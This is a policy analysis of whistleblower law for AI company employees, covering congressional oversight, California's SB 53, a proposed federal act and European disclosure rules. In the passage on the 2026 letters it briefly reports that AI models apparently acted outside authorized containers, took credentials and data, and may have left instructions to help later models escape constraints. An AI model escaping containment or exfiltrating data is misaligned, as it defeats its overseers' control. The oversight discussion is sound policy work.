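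The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, as the aviation whistleblower law does, but AI has no equivalent of the FAA for the department to notify about the danger. Congress could copy the aviation law's notice rule and name a recipient, such as the FTC for misleading safety reports. Otherwise, the Labor Department might learn about a missing pathogen test while investigating a whistleblower's demotion and have no duty to tell anyone who could act on it.

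In California, the researcher could go to court under SB 53 without waiting for an agency to finish. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal alone would not suspend the order. The researcher should still tell the attorney general about the demotion, because the managers' messages about it may show that they knew the missing test was important.

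## What can Congress do with a report from an AI company insider?

Congress writes the laws that federal agencies enforce, and its committees investigate companies to decide whether those laws need to change. Members of Congress can question an AI company in public and push a slow agency to act, but they can't order the company to withdraw a dangerous model. The tester with the bioweapon memo would be asking them to pressure people who can stop the release, such as the company's executives.

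### Letters, subpoenas and new laws

Most inquiries start with a letter to the company's chief executive. A subpoena is much stronger, but a member can't issue one alone.

| Tool | Who controls it | What it can force a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or request for a briefing | Any member | Nothing |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Nothing, if the witnesses come by invitation |
| Subpoena | The committee's majority, often through its chair | Testify or produce documents |
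| Pressure on an agency | Any member, but especially the committee that oversees the agency | Nothing directly, though the agency may investigate |
| New law | Both chambers and, usually, the president | Whatever the law requires |

If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department may decline, and a court fight could easily last longer than the AI model in question stays on the market.

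Agencies and courts, not Congress, decide whether to fine a company for a reckless release or give a dismissed employee their job back. Congress could pass a law letting a regulator block dangerous releases, but not in time to stop a model due out next week.

No one in Congress has a legal duty to act on a whistleblower's allegations, or even to report an alleged crime, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress’ Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*.

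Congress can still help when a report has also gone to an agency. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, notes in its guide *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022) that members can press a regulator to keep a case moving. If the researcher who found the missing pathogen test had heard nothing from the FTC for months, a letter from a committee that oversees the FTC might get someone there to read the complaint.

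### How would the tester approach Congress?

The House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds teaches members' staff how to work with whistleblowers, but it can't accept a whistleblower's report itself. It has only four employees. Its *2025 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues) records 258 consultations on individual cases with 28% of House offices. Staff from 57% of offices took at least one course that year.

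Orr notes in *Help Congress help whistleblowers* that congressional offices have no standard procedure for handling whistleblowers. The tester might therefore reach a trained caseworker with an encrypted reporting form, or an intern who has never dealt with a whistleblower.

The office also publishes advice for whistleblowers. If the tester followed the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, the approach would go roughly like this:

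1. The tester talks to a lawyer with experience of whistleblower cases.
2. They choose a committee or member. It might be a committee responsible for the subject, a member with a good record of helping whistleblowers, or the tester's own representative.
3. They agree on ground rules with the staff, including who may know the tester's name and how the office may use the evidence.
4. They give a short summary with a timeline, concentrating on the danger to the public. They do not bring documents to the first meeting.
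5. They supply a "roadmap" of the documents that Congress could request from the company.
6. They ask for something specific, such as a letter about the release or help against retaliation.

The tester should do all this on their own time and devices. They can also offer to explain technical documents and to draft questions for the company, which an office without AI specialists would probably welcome.

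Holding back the documents protects both the tester and congressional staff. If the tester sent them, the company might accuse the tester of theft or bring an expensive lawsuit, and staff could end up as witnesses. Congress may receive and use trade secrets without restriction, but that doesn't make it lawful for the tester to send them.

The roadmap is most useful to someone who can issue a subpoena. An office without that power can only ask for the test results, and asking warns the company that somebody has talked.

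### Majority and minority offices

The party with more seats in a chamber chairs its committees, and the chairs decide which hearings to hold. The senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, can write letters and question witnesses but usually can't summon them.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, ran into this limit in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. He led 18 members in asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). A month later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Johnson had given no sign of planning a broader push to regulate AI.

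A request from both parties is harder to ignore. A week before Casar's letter, Republican Andy Ogles, chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and its ranking Democrat, Delia Ramirez, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the breach (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI had more reason to cooperate with them, because a chair who gets no answer may be able to follow up with a subpoena.

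Democrats will take over the committees of both chambers in January, so if the tester writes to a Republican chair in December, that office will lose its control of subpoenas within weeks. Telling one office from each party would avoid this problem, but more people would know who the tester is.

### How confidentiality is kept and lost

A House rule forbids members and staff to "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021). The rule doesn't apply if the whistleblower consents in writing or has already gone public, or if two-thirds of a committee votes that naming them is in the public interest.

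The rule does not cover careless disclosures. It also applies only to public disclosure, so it would not clearly stop a staff member from naming the tester in a private call with the company's lobbyist. It lapses at the end of each two-year Congress, so the new House will have to adopt it again in January. The Senate had no similar rule and no equivalent office when The Signals Network wrote its guide in 2022.

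More seriously for AI employees, the rule covers only people who report under a federal law that gives them a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. The bioweapon tester may not be covered by such a law. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would probably bring AI employees under the House's confidentiality rule as well as protecting their jobs. The bill's supporters could emphasize this benefit more.

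A member's question to the company can expose the tester just as an attorney general's can. The House guidance warns staff that for many whistleblowers the "facts are their signature". A vaguer question would protect the tester better but would be easier for the company to dodge.

Since 2025, House staff have been able to use the encrypted messaging app Signal and encrypted web forms to talk to whistleblowers. These tools stop outsiders from reading a message on its way to Congress, but the recipient can still leak it. The Signals Network warns that Congress has "a long history of making information public, and not always on purpose". In one deliberate disclosure, Grassley's office gave reporters the OpenAI whistleblowers' 2024 letter to the SEC.

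Members of Congress also face less legal risk than the people who inform them. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause generally shields their legislative work from lawsuits, so a senator could read the memo aloud at a hearing without liability, but the company could still sue the tester for supplying it.

### Does the law protect a report to Congress?

Government employees have a constitutional right to communicate with Congress in their private capacity, but that right does not stop a private company from firing an employee who does the same. Employees of AI companies need a statute to protect them, and the existing statutes leave large gaps.

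| Law | Does it cover Congress? | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, members and committees | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules, mainly at public companies |
| SB 53 | Unclear | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's own rules |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably, if a committee is holding an investigation or hearing; less clear for one member | Violations of law |
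| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers, usually after the employee has tried to notify the employer |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, members and committees | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a danger; security lapses |

Meta is a public company and Google DeepMind belongs to one, so an employee of either who told a senator that the company had defrauded its investors could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley for protection from retaliation. The law would not protect the same employee for warning about a dangerous model if the company had been honest about that model.

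For the bioweapon tester in California, SB 53's protection for a report to Congress depends on whether Congress is "a federal authority", a phrase the law doesn't define. The phrase could include Congress, since it is a federal body whose committees have authority to investigate. California's lawmakers also chose "authority" instead of "agency", the word in the state's older whistleblower law, perhaps because they wanted a broader term.

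On the other hand, the phrase comes right after the attorney general, which suggests that it means a body that enforces the law. This supports LawAI's worry that the phrase may leave out legislators. A committee with subpoena power seems more likely to count as an "authority" than a single member, who can't make a company do anything. No court appears to have settled the question, and California could settle it by adding Congress to the list.

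Writing to California's attorney general first would reduce the risk, because SB 53 would protect that report. But the company could still fire the tester and argue that it did so because of the separate report to Congress, and a judge who read "federal authority" narrowly might accept that argument.

The federal bill would be much clearer because it names Congress. It also covers contractors and former employees, and protects people who assist a congressional investigation. An employee could not sign these rights away in a confidentiality agreement. The US Senate text does not mention congressional staff, who would almost always be the first to read a report. A court would probably treat telling a senator's staff as telling the senator, but adding staff to the text would remove the doubt.

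Until the bill passes, a subpoena may be the tester's best protection. Someone ordered to testify by a committee has a good answer if accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement. The tester's lawyer could ask a sympathetic committee chair to issue a subpoena before the tester gives any details.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, the best-known technology whistleblower, used this method. A former product manager at Facebook, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and gave them to the SEC, Congress and the press. She testified before a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021. According to The Signals Network, she worked with the offices of members of Congress who already focused on technology and sat on the relevant committees, and she gave evidence under subpoena.

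At Frances Haugen's Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal promised to do "anything and everything" to stop retaliation against her. Congress couldn't legally prevent Facebook from suing her, but his public promise would have made a lawsuit more embarrassing for the company.

Haugen's testimony drew a great deal of attention and helped inspire the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced four months later. The Senate passed the bill 91–3 in July 2024. It did not become law because the House had not voted on it when that Congress ended, more than three years after the hearing.

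Her case was also unusually favorable in ways the bioweapon tester's is not. Parents in both parties could understand the harm without any training, the documents were in plain English, and she had already left the company.

### OpenAI's staff and Senator Grassley

In July 2024, after employees warned that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model, five senators wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, they asked whether the company would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, 2024). In a letter on August 1, Senator Grassley asked what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements so that staff could go to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff*, 2024).

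In September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Saunders testified that for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy the next month. The senators may have hastened this, but it's hard to say by how much, because the company also faced the whistleblowers' SEC complaint and months of bad press.

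The clearest result was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Its protection for reports of security lapses covers almost exactly what Saunders described. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the hearing, became one of its sponsors.

Sen. Chuck Grassley said in 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him privately to "say that things aren't right", according to his office. He does not appear to have said publicly what they told him or whether anyone fixed the problems they raised. His public work on AI whistleblowers has mostly concerned their freedom to speak rather than the dangers they want to report.

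Even on that subject, Grassley has had limited success. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate's health and labor committee has jurisdiction over his bill. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, but neither chamber has passed it. Grassley is a powerful chair with allies in both parties, and he still hasn't gotten a popular bill through another committee, so the tester is unlikely to see a new law soon.

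### The letters of 2026

Casar's inquiry is the best test of what lawmakers in the minority can get from an AI company. On August 10, he and other members sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach and asked for answers by August 24. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

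OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar acknowledged that the reply revealed serious security errors, including poor isolation of the test environment. But the company did not release the logs he had asked for, and Casar complained that it also had not explained what happened to the credentials and data its models took.

Anthropic received a similar letter and, by Casar's account, did not fully answer most of the questions. One question was how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorized container. Casar's office called both companies' replies "insufficient" in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar is a critic of the companies, so he may have been hard to satisfy. Still, California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, did get a comparable number from OpenAI.

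On September 2, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Casar asked for better answers by September 15.

On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the signatories had no power to compel one.

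The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives October 1 as the end of its latest pause, so the pause may have ended four weeks before they asked. An employee could have told them whether it was still in effect.

Inside information would have helped in August too. OpenAI's reply left out the two employees' emailed warnings, and the October letter relied on the New York Times for them. If either employee had told Casar's office about the emails in August, Casar could have requested them by date. OpenAI could still have refused, but it couldn't have counted on him not knowing about them.

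### When is Congress worth telling?

A member of Congress can make a company's problem national news in a day, which a state office or an anonymous mailbox can rarely do. Publicity can change a company's plans without a new law, especially if its customers or investors are nervous. Because publicity is also the main thing the office of a minority-party member can offer, Congress is a poor choice for an employee who wants to remain unknown.

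The bioweapon tester should probably not start with Congress. Nobody there has to open the memo before the release, and SB 53 may not protect the tester for sending it to them. The tester could send it to the attorney general instead and ask a lawyer whether a committee chair would call the company's chief executive. If the chair agreed, the call might work faster than a lawsuit.

Congress is a better recipient for reports of dangerous but legal conduct, because it can change the law. An employee who knows that several companies leave alarming test results out of their safety reports may have nothing a prosecutor can use, but could help a committee write a better disclosure rule. This kind of report can wait until a lawyer has arranged confidentiality and a subpoena.

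A committee would need someone who understood the company's tests. But the ranking member of one committee thought it "would be a waste" for committee staff to spend time learning extensively about AI. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn the public about AI, the same lawmaker told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their credibility. An insider would do better with this lawmaker by describing one test result and what the company did about it than by predicting a catastrophe.

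The lawmaker wanted a special committee on AI to do the learning instead. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a bipartisan one, and Solender found wide support for it, though some members feared it would clash with existing committees. As of September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won. If he does, the committee could hire technical specialists and give AI employees an obvious office to write to. Its founding resolution could also fix one of the older committees' weaknesses by setting rules for handling whistleblowers' evidence before the first report arrives.

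## When should telling the press, the public or outside researchers be protected?

If the company, the attorney general and Congress all ignore the bioweapon memo, the tester could still give it to a newspaper or post it online. Publicity can pressure a company within hours, even when no official has the power to stop a release. But American whistleblower laws rarely protect private-sector employees who go public. Some European laws do, under certain conditions.

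An employee can also turn to independent safety researchers, who may understand the evidence better than anyone else outside the company. But American whistleblower laws hardly mention such researchers.

### When European laws protect going public

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public in any of these situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
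- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

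Suppose the tester works in Paris and the release is a week away. The model would be out before a three-month wait for an authority ended, so the tester would rely on the danger to the public. If the company plans to let anyone download the model, the damage would be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it could argue that it can withdraw the model at any time, but the tester could reply that nobody can reverse a biological attack.

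The Directive also limits what the tester may publish. Under Article 21, whistleblowers escape liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The tester could probably publish the finding that the safeguards fail, but not the prompts that defeat them.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is stricter. A worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must convince an employment tribunal that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must also meet one of three conditions:

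1. They had already told their employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
2. They reasonably believed that their employer would punish them for telling either one.
3. No prescribed person covers the subject, and they reasonably believed that someone would hide or destroy the evidence if they told their employer.

If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the worker doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, but the other requirements still apply. The planned release of a model that helps people make biological weapons might well qualify. Even so, a tester in London would take a bigger legal risk than one in Paris, because a tribunal would decide only afterward whether going to a newspaper had been reasonable.

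### What American law protects

SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act don't forbid public disclosure, but neither expressly protects it. An employee who goes public would have to find protection elsewhere, and the company could try to enforce its confidentiality agreement.

Many federal employees in the United States already have the right to go directly to the public. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them when they disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even to a reporter, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. Gitau and colleagues therefore overstate their point when they call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees do this.

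The air marshal Robert MacLean tested this right. In 2003, soon after a warning about a hijacking plot, the government canceled air marshals' overnight missions to save money. MacLean complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the government reversed the decision within a day of the story. It fired MacLean in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because an agency's regulations, but no statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

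MacLean's case shows publicity at its best, because the danger was urgent, officials had already declined to act, and the public could understand the problem without technical help. But potential hijackers could also have learned from the story which flights would be unguarded, and it might have done harm if the government had not quickly reversed its decision.

### The amendment proposed in July 2026

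AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group, want Congress to add public disclosure to the federal AI bill. Their proposal, by Gitau and colleagues, would protect an employee who goes public if any one of these conditions applies:

- The employee first reported through internal or external channels, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable period.
- The employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
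- The employee reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal would not protect the disclosure of classified information.

| Law or proposal | Must the person report elsewhere before going public? | What information does it leave unprotected? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, to an authority, unless there is an urgent danger or a report would be risky or useless | Classified information; details not needed to reveal the breach |
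| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Often, but not if the failure is exceptionally serious | Anything it is a crime to disclose |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal employees) | No | Classified information; information that a statute specifically protects |
| SB 53 | Does not expressly protect public disclosure | Not applicable |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Does not expressly protect public disclosure | Not applicable |
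| AIWI and CARMA's amendment | Yes, to the company or an authority, unless there is an urgent danger or a report would be risky or useless | Classified information |

The amendment is more permissive than the Directive in one important way, because an employee could go public after reporting only to the company. Under the amendment, the two OpenAI employees whose executives dismissed their warnings about monitoring could have gone straight to a newspaper. A regulator might then have learned about the problem from the news, although it could have investigated quietly if the employees had come to it first.

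The exception for retaliation may also be too broad. Many whistleblowers reasonably expect their company to punish them for reporting internally, and the wording does not clearly require them to consider reporting to an authority instead. Congress could fix this by also requiring whistleblowers to reasonably believe that an authority could not help. An employee facing an urgent danger would not need this exception.

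Excluding classified information is sensible but does not deal with the most dangerous material in an AI company. A model's instructions for growing a pathogen are probably not classified if a private company's staff produced them in a test. Under the amendment as written, an employee could claim protection after publishing the full transcript of that test. Adding a rule like the Directive's, which protects disclosing only what is necessary to reveal the problem, would help.

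Gitau and colleagues also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because it would let companies innovate freely while their employees alerted the public to risks. This argument is less convincing, because a warning helps only if an insider notices the danger, is willing to speak and reaches people who can do something about it. If nobody can stop the release, the public may only learn about the danger sooner.

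Their better argument is that employees must now either stay within official channels that aren't working or go public and lose their protection. This is a particular problem in AI, where the attorney general may believe everything in the memo and still have no law to enforce.

### Why a newspaper is different from an attorney general

The tester can't take back a public disclosure. If an attorney general's technical consultant finds that the tester misread the transcripts, the office can close the file. But if the tester has already posted the memo online, a correction may reach only some of the people who saw it, and anyone who copied the prompts can keep them.

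An experienced journalist can reduce these risks by checking the story with other experts, asking the company for its account and leaving out dangerous details. But the tester can't control what the newspaper prints. The journalist will also want to see evidence, so the tester may have to break a confidentiality agreement before knowing whether the story will run.

Even a short public warning, such as "this model can help make a biological weapon", can help attackers. Before the model's release, the warning puts pressure on the company to delay, but afterwards attackers can use it to choose which model to try. The case for going public is therefore strongest while the company can still prevent the harm, which is also when the tester has had the least time to try other recipients.

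### Jacob Coxon's warning

An employee can warn the public without revealing confidential evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on September 8, 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he was worried about unsafe development practices and thought people were underestimating AI's capabilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

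Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. He told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His equity may have been worth a great deal. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median yearly pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity.

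Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that the company had no plan yet. He also wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, his agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

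Politicians responded within days. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff. Most lawmakers calling for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the House speaker to convene a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon did not prompt that bill, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for some time.

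New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify on October 5. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council was considering a bill that would give whistleblowers who reported violations a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies. A public warning had helped bring Coxon to an official body that could question the companies.

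But a general warning gives investigators little to check. People can debate Coxon's central claim, that competition makes companies careless, without seeing any documents. The bioweapon tester claims that one model fails one set of tests. If the tester published only "my company is gambling with our lives", few readers could tell that a particular release was the problem.

Whistleblower laws also protect opinions poorly, because they generally cover people who disclose information. British courts, for example, look for enough specific facts in what a worker says. An employee who posts a vague but harmless warning might therefore have less protection than one who reveals a detailed secret. Lawmakers could add a separate rule forbidding AI companies to punish staff for criticizing them over safety, which the Right to Warn signatories asked companies to promise not to do. Employees who publish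 confidential evidence would still have to meet conditions like those in the July amendment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers at different AI companies and nonprofits often discuss safety problems with each other. An outside researcher can tell an employee whether a test result is alarming without publishing it. But such a conversation can expose company secrets, and the employee and the company may disagree about whether it did.

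On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

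OpenAI said in its first statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

The three published a four-page letter on October 8, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees and other oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on September 1. They also denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting outside auditors' access. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

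They also gave individual accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job."
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
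- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

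OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the specific violations were or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

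Constantin describes reports from later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three had shared and with whom.

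### What the dispute leaves unclear

The public evidence isn't good enough to decide who is right. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason not to describe sensitive information in public, but withholding it makes the company's accusation hard to check. The researchers' letter is detailed, but they have an interest in clearing their names.

Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. A company can reasonably wonder why employees who handle secrets set their chats with an outsider to delete automatically. But people also use this setting for ordinary privacy, and its use doesn't show what anyone wrote. If the messages are gone, the researchers may be unable to prove the chats were harmless.

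Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, and Wang's had nothing to do with outside researchers. So talking to Greenblatt may not explain all three firings. The reasons could all reflect the pattern of misconduct that OpenAI alleges, or they could be pretexts.

Wang warned other employees, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI disputes the first half of this. But even employees who accept the company's account might now hesitate to ask an outside researcher a harmless question, because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. The company could reduce this fear by publishing clear examples of what staff may discuss with outsiders, without revealing anything about the three cases.

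### Which laws cover talking to outside researchers?

No American whistleblower law clearly protects an AI company employee who privately tells METR or Redwood Research about a danger. SB 53 stops a company from forbidding covered employees to write to the attorney general about a danger, but not from forbidding them to discuss it with an outside researcher such as Greenblatt. California's older law and the federal trade-secret immunity don't cover disclosures to outside researchers either.

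The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help either. It would protect someone who assists in an investigation related to a protected disclosure, and Korbak had helped METR with an investigation. But that investigation was private and done at OpenAI's request, and a court might limit the bill's protection to official ones.

The three researchers say they gave outsiders nothing confidential, which would also make it hard for them to claim that OpenAI punished them for disclosing a danger. A claim based on warnings they had given inside the company would probably be stronger, if they had given any that the law protects. California presumes retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report protected by the state's older law, but the company can rebut the presumption.

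European law is broader but still a poor fit. The EU Directive's preamble mentions civil society organizations among the recipients of public disclosures, so an employee in Paris who sent a confidential question to a nonprofit might have to meet the same conditions as one who gave the story to a newspaper. British law is more flexible because a tribunal must consider who received the information. It would probably be more willing to protect a worker who consulted one expert in confidence than one who posted the same facts online, but even the first worker would have to pass the other tests.

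For now, an employee who needs an outside expert to examine confidential evidence should go through a lawyer. This is slower and more expensive than messaging a friend, but much safer.

### Naming outside experts in advance

Lawmakers could let employees consult a short list of designated experts. The attorney general might choose several research organizations and require them to store evidence securely, keep it confidential and turn down cases where they have a conflict of interest. A covered employee could then show one of them the relevant transcripts and be as protected as if they had written to the attorney general.

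The tester could first consult a designated biosecurity group. If its experts find that the dangerous procedure is already in standard textbooks, the tester can drop the matter without accusing anyone. If they find a serious new danger, the tester can send the attorney general a much stronger report. Unlike AIWI's Third Opinion, which asks people not to share secrets, this arrangement would let the experts examine the actual evidence.

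A company could reasonably object that it would lose control over who sees its secrets. But an attorney general's list would contain a few vetted organizations with enforceable duties, and employees would have less reason to consult friends on private phones. The company would also know in advance which contacts were lawful. If it accused an employee of sharing too much, a court could compare what the employee sent with written rules instead of weighing arguments about trust.

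Companies could start protecting reports to outsiders without a new law. The EU Directive lets an outside organization run a company's internal channel, and British law treats a report as internal if the worker gives it to an outsider under a procedure the employer has authorized. An American company could write a similar arrangement into its policy, though the company could later withdraw it. For someone in Korbak's job, the policy should also specify what they may tell an auditor and who can approve exceptions.

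Independence would be harder to guarantee, because many of the best experts depend on AI companies for access to models, and some have close friends or former colleagues there. Adding university scientists to the list would help, though they might know less about the newest models.

The experts would need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that an independent evaluator might discover that a company had published only its favorable results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. The federal bill would probably not protect the evaluator from that company, because the evaluator works for someone else. The proposed remedy would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, and would forbid retaliation by any organization that can influence their work under a contract. An evaluator would then have a legal claim if the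 company cut off their access for reporting what they found.

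## What must an authority do after it receives a report?

Suppose the bioweapon tester sends the memo to California's attorney general, and somebody there files it unread. SB 53 still forbids the company to punish the tester. The office has probably broken no law either, because whistleblower protection binds employers, not the officials who receive reports. To make an official look at the danger, lawmakers have to impose separate duties:

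- acknowledge the report
- assess how serious and credible it is
- investigate it
- forward it, if another agency is better placed to act
- protect the reporter's identity
- tell the reporter the result
- publish statistics

A law can impose any of these duties without the others. California's attorney general must publish a yearly report but has no deadline for reading a warning. When the office refers a hotline warning to another agency, the referral is only for "review and possible investigation", as LawAI puts it, so that agency may decide not to investigate.

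### The federal bill has deadlines for the job, not the danger

If the tester's company retaliated and the tester filed a complaint, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give the Labor Department 60 days to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. The bill borrows this procedure from aviation law.

The US Senate text does not require anyone to investigate the reported hazard, or even to reply to the worker. The Labor Department or a judge could order "any other appropriate remedy", but only for retaliation against the worker.

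Nuclear power has a better arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. An NRC brochure explains that the agency can't give a worker their job back, so a worker who suffers retaliation has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. But under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), if the worker says the company hasn't resolved their safety concern, NRC staff must evaluate it whatever the Labor Department does. If the NRC first learns of the concern from the Labor Department, its staff get a copy of the complaint, open a safety case and contact the worker.

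### Three procedures with deadlines

The EU Whistleblower Directive, the NRC and the US Office of Special Counsel all set deadlines for handling reports. The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees, so an evaluator at the government's AI testing center could use it to report wrongdoing there, but an AI company's employees could not use it to report their employer.

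| Duty | EU Whistleblower Directive | Office of Special Counsel | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Within 7 days | No deadline in the statute | Letter normally within 30 days |
| Assess | "Diligently", with no separate deadline | Within 45 days | Review board normally meets within 30 days, sooner in an emergency |
| Investigate | Not in every case | The agency concerned must investigate and report within 60 days, if the disclosure passes the first assessment | As much as the review board thinks the case needs |
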